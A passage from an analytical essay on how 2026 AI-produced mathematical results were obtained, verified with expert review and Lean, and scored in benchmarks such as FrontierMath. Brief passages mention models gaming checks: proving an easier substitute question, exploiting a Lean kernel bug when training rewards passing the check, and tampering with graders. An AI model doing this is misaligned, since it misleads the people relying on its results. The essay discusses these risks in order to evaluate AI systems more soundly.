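Each of these steps makes sense for solving a problem but is a poor way to measure a model. The later agents had a better model, more help and a partial solution that the earlier agents lacked. The result shows what OpenAI's staff and system could achieve together. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

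The agents reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among the first, the concentrated effort took at most about 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI reports that the work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages for all the problems. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents probably produced most of their text while working alone. More than half the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI's announcement includes no solution to any of the other five open Millennium problems.

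Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the share used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with an Axios report that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". A company seems unlikely to spend so much on one test item unless it wanted the solution.

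Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Wherever that method came from, the theorem was already a goal when the agents proved it.

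### One prompt to one agent

The results OpenAI released on October 6 came from a process much closer to an ordinary benchmark. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of them were a single agent's responses to a single prompt. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most thorough public service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, which is far too little to run another group of 10,000 agents.

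When every problem gets one prompt and a similar amount of work, staff can count the successes and compare the total with the next model's. Leech and colleagues report results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model received, so most attempts led to nothing that OpenAI published.

At least one important result came about differently. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, but until then nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI says that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours of computing. The extra effort suggests that staff wanted this theorem in particular, but OpenAI's statement does not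 establish that.

Some of the October results also depend on one another. One proof concerns equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether a solution in fractions exists. Mathematicians had known the corresponding fact for whole numbers since 1970. The 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the result about the zeta function.

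The August release had been cheap too. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 per solution, at the public rates for Sol, another of its models. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model. OpenAI presents the ten as a selection, but does not say how staff chose the problems or whether they returned to promising ones.

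### An algorithm for 3-SAT without human input

Three weeks after the October release, both companies announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle with a long list of true-or-false conditions. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try, more than 10³⁰. Methods known before 2026 were faster than trying them all, but their worst-case running time still had an exponent proportional to *n*, the number of variables. The hypothesis was that no method could bring this exponent below some fixed fraction of *n*.

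Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent falls below every fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough. The notation *o*(*n*) means a quantity that becomes a negligible fraction of *n* as *n* grows. For example, the square root of *n* is a tenth of *n* when *n* is 100, and a hundredth when *n* is 10,000. The new algorithm's exponent may shrink much more slowly relative to *n* than the square root does, but any such decline toward zero is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

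The algorithm makes no random choices, and it also solves the harder problem of counting the combinations that satisfy all the conditions. For example, the condition "*x* or *y* or *z*" fails only when all three variables are false, so seven of the eight combinations satisfy it. A puzzle has a solution exactly when the count is above zero, so the count also gives the answer to the original question.

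Anthropic says an internal research model found the core 3-SAT algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the paper appeared eleven days later. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used 130 billion tokens, about 9,000 times as many. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, that would be about 13 million tokens each, close to the total for the 3-SAT algorithm. A theorem's importance is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a company used to produce it.

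"No human input" describes how the model worked, but doesn't explain why it was working on 3-SAT. Anthropic's statement is compatible with two explanations: somebody there may have included the problem in a large test set, or may have chosen it because refuting the hypothesis would be a major result. Staff may hope for a solution that the model then finds without help, and they may also guide the model through an attempt that began as a test.

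### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's staff had already deliberately given Claude a famous problem. Scientific American reports that most serious mathematicians avoid the Riemann hypothesis because they expect to waste their time, and that a team at Anthropic thought wasted time would matter less to a model "free of mortality". This led to Sumner's request in August.

Anthropic describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. In the second, after Sumner told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, agents to which it assigned parts of the task. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new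 lower bound concerning the zeros.

Anthropic accurately calls this bound an unintended byproduct. It came from an attempt to prove a famous conjecture, and nothing in Anthropic's description of the sessions resembles a fixed test with a score.

The November proof grew out of a longer collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge had wanted to work on the problem since his student days. He guided Claude towards an approach he had seen work in a simpler setting, and the model did much of the work that followed.

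The proof gives a tighter limit than OpenAI's October result on the error in a standard formula for the number of primes below *x*. Ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, the October result limits the error to about *x* to the power 7/8, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about the square root of *x*. When *x* is 10⁴⁰, there are about 10³⁸ primes below it, and the error is at most about 10³⁵ under the October result and about 10²⁰ under the Riemann hypothesis.

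In the simpler setting, polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there long ago, and one of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 6 has at most six roots, counted with repetition. If each root occurs three times, as in (*x* − 1)³(*x* − 2)³, there can be only two different ones. Stepanov built polynomials that vanish many times at each point he wanted to count, which gave him a strong upper limit on the number of points.

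Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge compares the missing step to differentiating whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another and takes the place of one more repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

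Rubinstein has begun a guide to the argument for human readers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two supporting estimates and one main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Lean checks confirmed both forms.

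Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, begins with a technique OpenAI announced in its October 6 release and ends on November 16. A theorem from one company's test run thus helped start a successful attempt at another company. Alpöge's attempt was not a test of Claude, because he chose the problem years before the model existed and steered the work towards a proof.

### How well "byproduct" fits

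The August and October results look like joint products of testing rather than byproducts. Economists call wool and mutton joint products because a sheep farmer plans for both, while "byproduct" suggests something unplanned. OpenAI learned in May that its evaluations could yield theorems worth publishing, so it had good reason to expect papers from the later tests, as well as information about what its models could do. OpenAI gives a further motive in its October announcement, where it presents the evaluation of internal models as a way to develop better tools for scientists.

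| Result | What the company or author states | What one has to infer | Does "byproduct" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Staff were evaluating a general model on a collection of Erdős problems | Staff gave this problem no extra effort before the proof appeared | Yes |
| Ten results, August | OpenAI evaluates models on open problems during development | Staff expected publishable theorems | Partly: a joint product |
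| Bound on zeta zeros, August | An unintended byproduct of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis | The attempt was more than a capability test | Yes, but of an attempted proof |
| Euler without force, September | One of several easier problems in the run, and a surprise | Staff did not single it out beforehand | Mostly |
| Navier–Stokes, September | An evaluation at first, then a decision to devote resources to this problem | The rumour made a quick solution more attractive | Only at the start |
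| October results | Mostly one prompt to one agent | Staff expected publishable theorems; the zeta result may have been a target | Partly: a joint product |
| 3-SAT, October (Anthropic) | A model found the core algorithm without human input | Why the model was working on the problem | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge guided Claude towards a proof | Little | No |

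## How an answer is checked when no answer is known

An open problem has no stored solution to compare an answer with, so a grader has to check whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new, and whether it answers the question mathematicians meant to ask. A proof can pass two of these checks and fail the third. The proof Barreto posted on Christmas morning, even if correct, was not a new result because Erdős had settled the problem in 1977.

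### Expert readers and model reviewers

The traditional check is a specialist who reads the proof and looks for errors. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, discusses this role in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts a claim only when the argument leaves no choice. Referees and colleagues who interrupt a seminar play the sceptic. Experience makes some of them very fast. Friedman recalls a famous mathematician who needed one conversation to find conditions that he and his adviser had taken months to work out.

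Such readers are scarce. In the February round of First Proof, OpenAI's model gave full arguments in specialised fields, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In the June round, thirty referees together graded at most 40 solutions, from four systems on ten problems. At that rate, 4,000 answers would need about 3,000 referees.

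Companies therefore also use models as reviewers, and some evidence suggests that models do this well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for objective mistakes in published papers on AI and proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of those it identified. But finding mistakes is easier than certifying that a proof has none. A reviewer that catches nine of ten errors helps the author but leaves the proof wrong.

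Google DeepMind used a model as reviewer in the February round. After its system had produced an answer, DeepMind used a second prompt to instruct the model to act as an "expert peer reviewer", search for logical fallacies, explain any fatal flaw and rewrite any solution it could repair. The commentary *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* objects that this was self-correction disguised as a formatting step. The quoted instructions contain no mathematics, so they gave the model no human ideas about the problem, but they did give it another chance to get the answer right. A model's approval of its own work is also weak evidence, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

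### Why rare successes need a strict checker

Suppose a model gives 4,000 answers, of which 200 are right. A checker passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 76 of the 3,800 wrong answers, and 276 answers in all. About 28% of the answers that pass are wrong, even though the checker is wrong about fewer than 2% of all the answers.

The same checker would do much better with a stronger model. If 2,000 of the 4,000 answers were right, it would let through 40 wrong ones, only 2% of those that passed. If just 20 were right, it would let through about 80, and four in five of the answers that passed would be wrong. In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right and the checker passes a share *f* of the wrong ones, the wrong share among those that pass is

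*f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Almost none of the accepted answers are wrong when the model's success rate is much higher than the share of wrong answers the checker passes, and almost all are wrong when it is much lower. Tests on open problems often fall between these extremes. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. With that success rate and a checker that passes 2% of wrong answers, about 39% of the accepted answers would be wrong. In the example with 200 right answers, a checker could pass only about one in 1,900 wrong answers if fewer than 1% of accepted answers are to be wrong.

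A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it independently passes 2% of wrong answers, it would let through only one or two of the 76 that the first checker passed. But two copies of the same model may well accept the same bad argument. If the second checker passes half of the 76, 38 remain, and 16% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

### Programs that test a proposed object

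Some problems ask for a particular object, which a program can test without checking a proof. For example, the smallest solution of *x*² − 61*y*² = 1 in positive whole numbers is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980. Finding it by trying values of *y* one by one would take hundreds of millions of attempts, but a single line of code can confirm that it satisfies the equation. A wrong answer hardly ever passes such a test unless the program has a bug, so the test works even when correct answers are very rare.

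Epoch AI built its set of open problems around the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Each problem has its own verification program, which Epoch AI tests on variants of the problem with known solutions. If a model's answer passes, Epoch AI adds it to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

This method rules out many important questions. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but testing candidates cannot show that no such object exists. The set is therefore weighted towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI accepts that AI may be unusually good at such problems. It also guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could confirm.

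Some of the programs provide strong evidence rather than proof. For example, mathematicians believe nobody can factor certain very large numbers quickly without a general breakthrough. A model that factored them within the time limit would almost certainly have found something interesting, but this would not prove its method always works.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean can check whole arguments, including proofs that something does not exist. Until recently, formalization was too slow to use for grading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 person-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

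When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms, but it may not match the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example of a mismatch in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's formal version covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

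Lean raises no error here, because a false statement can be grammatical. It would reject any attempted proof, so nobody could use this version to claim the theorem. But a model asked to prove or refute the formal statement could set all three numbers to zero, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation. A careless reader might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive removes the problem.

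Models can also create a mismatch themselves. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that a model may replace a question with an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. A program called Comparator guards against this. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* explains that a person first writes a challenge file with gaps, which might ask for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. The model fills the gaps, perhaps with 38, and Comparator compares its solution with the original challenge.

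Someone still has to write the challenge correctly, which can be a large job. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, lacks many of the definitions that research needs. Xena describes a formal statement, without proof, of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* asks users to report and fix statements that do not match their intended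 meaning.

Lean itself can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. According to the Lean team's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian, the team released a fix an hour after receiving a report with a much smaller example of the bug.

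Exploiting the bug required a deliberately constructed proof, and an honest proof was very unlikely to trigger it. But models that learn by trial and error may find such shortcuts if training rewards them for passing the check. Comparator did not stop the exploit. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Running several checkers makes a false pass much less likely, but not impossible.

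Other false proofs depend on extra assumptions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of code that Lean marked as correct. The security company had found a function for cutting up text that returned an empty result under Lean's logical definition but the entire text when run as compiled code. Together the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel had worked properly, but the proof relied on the compiled code, which added an axiom. A command that lists a proof's axioms revealed it.

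Checking a Lean proof also requires a computer powerful enough to run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes OpenAI's Lean code as something "anyone" can check, which is roughly true for code of ordinary size. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He finished only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

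### How much of the October release Lean covers

OpenAI published Lean code for "many of the proofs" in its October release of 722 papers and promised to add more. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

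Even the 45% overstates how many main results Lean has confirmed. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. He notes that nobody had yet systematically checked the rest of the code, although he had no reason to expect it to fail.

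OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake.

As of mid-November, OpenAI had still withdrawn only three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%. The share of papers that are wrong is at least that high and could be higher. Mathematicians had only begun to review the papers when OpenAI withdrew the three, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) noted that day. The withdrawals also show that one error can force the withdrawal of several papers when they build on one another.

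A release can include a complete Lean proof of a famous result and still make claims in its papers that Lean has not checked. In December, OpenAI released a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, and a public build report records that Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it by a reversible map that is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but Lean did not check this claim. It also did not check the argument in the lead paper, because the Lean proof reaches the result by a different route. Experts still need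 to check both the claim and the argument, and have only begun to do so.

Friedman has a more general objection. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he knows a result is true only once he has studied the argument. His objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to build on a theorem, but a tester who only has to mark an answer right or wrong can rely on Lean, provided someone has checked the statement and the axioms.

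### Whether the result is new

Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement and has no information about the literature, so it would accept a correct proof of a theorem published decades ago.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The model had searched the literature effectively and found published solutions that Bloom had missed, as *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck conceded that "only solutions in the literature were found", and his colleague Kevin Weil deleted his post about the results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

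GPT-5's answers were useful because they let Bloom correct his list. They were evidence that it could search well, but not that it could prove new theorems.

No search can prove that a result is new, because an earlier solution may be in another language, use different terms, or appear as a minor remark in a paper about something else. Graders can reduce the risk of missing one by asking specialists and searching widely before they announce anything. Models can help with the search because they are good at finding existing solutions, the same skill that misled OpenAI's staff.

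Tech Jack Solutions contrasts the October 2025 episode with the unit distance disproof of May 2026. Outsiders examined the October claims after the announcement, and Bloom documented the errors. Bloom was also one of the outside mathematicians who verified the unit distance disproof. A reader who knows the field can judge correctness and novelty together.

Novelty is also a matter of degree, so a simple mark for it does not show how far a model went beyond what it had read. Scientific American reports that the key step in one proof by OpenAI's Astra combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

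### Whether it answers the intended question

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct and new, but specialists disagree about whether it answers the right question. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 allows in statement C. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof unambiguously meets the official wording, but that most experts think of the problem without the force and want to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion.

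A simpler equation shows why a force can seem like a loophole. Suppose a speed *v* changes at the rate −*v* + *f*, where −*v* is friction and *f* is an outside force. Without the force, friction slows *v* towards zero. With it, a solver can choose any motion first and then work out the force it needs. For *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, that force is *f* = 1/(1 − *t*)² + 1/(1 − *t*). This force also becomes infinite, so it would not be allowed in the official problem, which requires a smooth force. That requirement makes the task very hard, but the solver can still design the force to fit the breakdown.

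Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepts that OpenAI settled the official problem but considers the more important one unsolved. Diego Córdoba replies that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one "makes complete sense". He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the previous few years developing a way to produce a breakdown with a specially designed force.

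Córdoba's reply is a good defence of allowing forces in general, since gravity acts on almost every fluid people study. It is a weaker defence of this particular force, which Howlett describes as very contrived and unlike anything that could occur in the real world. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed, and that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the version without a force. Silvestre thinks this essentially proves that the version with a force was a different problem from the one specialists wanted to solve.

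OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize. The Next Web takes that decision as the clearest sign of how well OpenAI thinks its result measures up to the prize's formal criteria. The inference is weak, because the proof meets the official wording and a company might decline the prize for many other reasons, including the dispute over credit.

The attempt succeeded as a test of the model. Fefferman had fixed the wording 26 years earlier, and it would be unfair to fail an answer for using an option the question openly offers. It is still an open problem whether a viscous fluid can break down without an outside force, and a tester could give that problem to the next model.

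## What score such a test gives

To calculate a score from a list of solved problems, a reader needs to know how many problems the company gave the model in total. Ten solved problems is a success rate of 83% if the model was given twelve, but less than 0.1% if it was given twelve thousand. The score also depends on how staff chose the problems, how much computing they allowed for each, how many tries the model had, and how much help it got from people.

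Tao made this complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, saying that most evidence about AI and open problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom, who build on his criticisms, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add that companies rarely run different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell when models first became able to solve them.

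The number of tries alone can greatly change a result. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. If a company reports "solved" without the number of tries, readers can't tell whether the model had one try or three.

Without counts of attempts, it is also hard to compare fields of mathematics. Quanta Magazine observed in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős problems. Models may be unusually good at such problems, but Bloom's website also gives everyone a convenient list of them to try, and more attempts produce more successes. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the failures in each field.

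### The October figures

OpenAI published an attempt count with its October release. It had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, who have asked companies to report failures. According to OpenAI, its repository contains statistics on the attempted problems, estimates of the computing used, expressed in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

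TechSpot reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the resulting papers into 372 groups. The ratio of groups to problems, 9.3%, is not a success rate, because many groups do not settle exactly one of the 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues, who treat each group as one problem, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of them and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They also report that 42% come with a complete Lean proof.

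| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The 5.9% is the closest of these figures to an ordinary test score, in which a partly solved problem usually earns nothing. The 3.9% is a low estimate of how much was right, because a proof without Lean code can still be correct. The numerator also includes at least one result, on the zeta function, that did not come from the standard procedure and strictly belongs in a separate count.

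OpenAI's announcement gives no rule for choosing the problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) calls them research problems, a term that covers both a minor question from last year's preprint and the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate of 9.3% with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems were probably harder, since the later release contains far stronger mathematics, so the fall is less alarming than it would be on a fixed set of problems.

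The cost of a result should also include failed attempts. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each published result. There were nearly 11 attempts for every group of results, so if failures used as much computing as successes, each group cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

The only figure for the ten August results comes from a rumour. In early September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, passed on "word on the math streets of SF" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. The user calculated a success rate of about 2%. The rumour is unconfirmed, and the rate could be higher than 2% even if the 500 is right, because OpenAI presented the ten as a selection and may have left out lesser problems that the model solved. The difference between 2% and 9.3% is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's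 models became more than four times as good between August and October.

### Google DeepMind's full count

Google DeepMind had published a much fuller account in January. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an AI system 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The system writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as the research agent Aletheia.

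The system's own checking step flagged 212 of the 700 answers as possibly correct. People then narrowed these to 27 serious candidates and graded 200 of the 212. Of those 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 were meaningfully correct, because most of the other 50 interpreted the question in a way Erdős had not intended.

Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new. Within a week of posting the paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified one of the five, problem 935, as an independent rediscovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written in November, gives the number of open problems solved as four.

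A company that published only its successes could have accurately reported any of three rates for this run: 9% for the 63 technically correct answers out of 700, 1.9% for the 13 meaningful ones, or 0.7% for the five that were apparently new. The highest rate is more than twelve times the lowest.

The figures also show that a model can be poor at checking its own work. At least 63 of the 700 answers were technically correct, so at most 637 were wrong. The checker passed at least 137 of the wrong answers, or at least 21% of them. Because so few answers were right, more than two thirds of those it passed were flawed.

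Even with full counting, 1.9% is an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 include both new proofs and discoveries of existing ones, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example from the same month. Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro appeared to have solved, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the school Olympiad.

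Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they addressed had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". If so, their test mainly measured how many neglected problems the list contained, and a list of famous problems would have given a lower score.

Splitting a problem into parts can also distort a count. Another Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that those nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

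### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, its set of unsolved problems with answers that a program can check, in January 2026 with 14 problems, and the set had 50 by August. Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI sorts them into four levels of importance:

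- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if a typical piece of their work solved problems like this.
- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: a typical mathematician in any field would want to know, and the result might be among the year's best.

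One of the major advances would be a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a rare pattern of symmetry called M23. Mathematicians believe one exists, but no known method can find it. A program can quickly check a proposed polynomial. A breakthrough would be an algorithm that decides whether a knot comes undone if its string may pass through itself once. No program can test an algorithm on every knot, so Epoch AI typically checks general constructions on hard cases that nobody has solved.

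The people who proposed the problems also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of solving each one. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI warns that many of them thought their guesses might be "no better than noise".

Epoch AI usually tests leading models when they come out. As of July, each model got four runs at each problem, with a programming environment, a web search tool and a limit of one million output tokens per run. A problem counts as solved if any of the four runs solves it. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis used 14 million output tokens, so a model could fail to solve a problem within this limit but solve it with a higher one.

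Epoch AI described the set as "essentially a preregistration". In a preregistered experiment, researchers commit to their methods and how they will interpret possible results before they collect data, which stops them from adjusting the standard afterwards. In January, Epoch AI listed circumstances in which it would discount a solution, such as a person supplying the main idea, the solution following mostly from an existing theorem, or a company running a conventional search on a supercomputer for a month.

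In the first attempts, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve variants with known answers but failed on the real problems, sometimes giving up after recognising that the question was open. The first problem to be solved was in the lowest of the four levels. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulates Kevin Barreto, the student who had posted the Christmas proof, and Liam Price on solving a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had tried it several more times without success. According to Metaculus' forecasting page *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, the official count of solved problems was still one or fewer on May 1.

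By September people and models were solving problems together often enough that Epoch AI changed its rules. It had previously credited AI only when a model worked completely on its own, and marked all other solutions as human. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that several solutions came from people who directed a model through many rounds but would probably have failed without it. Such solutions are now labelled "human + AI", although the same work could have counted as human in August.

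Without a percentage score, results on the set can be summarized in statements such as "models have solved a moderately interesting problem but no major advance". An unsolvable problem in the set does little harm to such a summary, but in a percentage score it would count as a failure for every model.

Companies can also buy access to the checking programs, and as of July only OpenAI had. Buyers who solve a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed it. The published condition does not mention failures, so a buyer could fail a thousand times on a problem and report only the attempt that worked.

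### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's second public test does give a percentage. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom chose from his website. He wanted the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much, and he made this selection partly to address that.

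The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a conjecture is a fair test question even if it is false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the formal statements. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has mathematical software and a stored collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access or human help. The Lean check runs in a separate, isolated environment so that the model cannot tamper with it. The code is public, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contrasts this openness with AI companies' limited disclosure of how they obtained their most impressive results.

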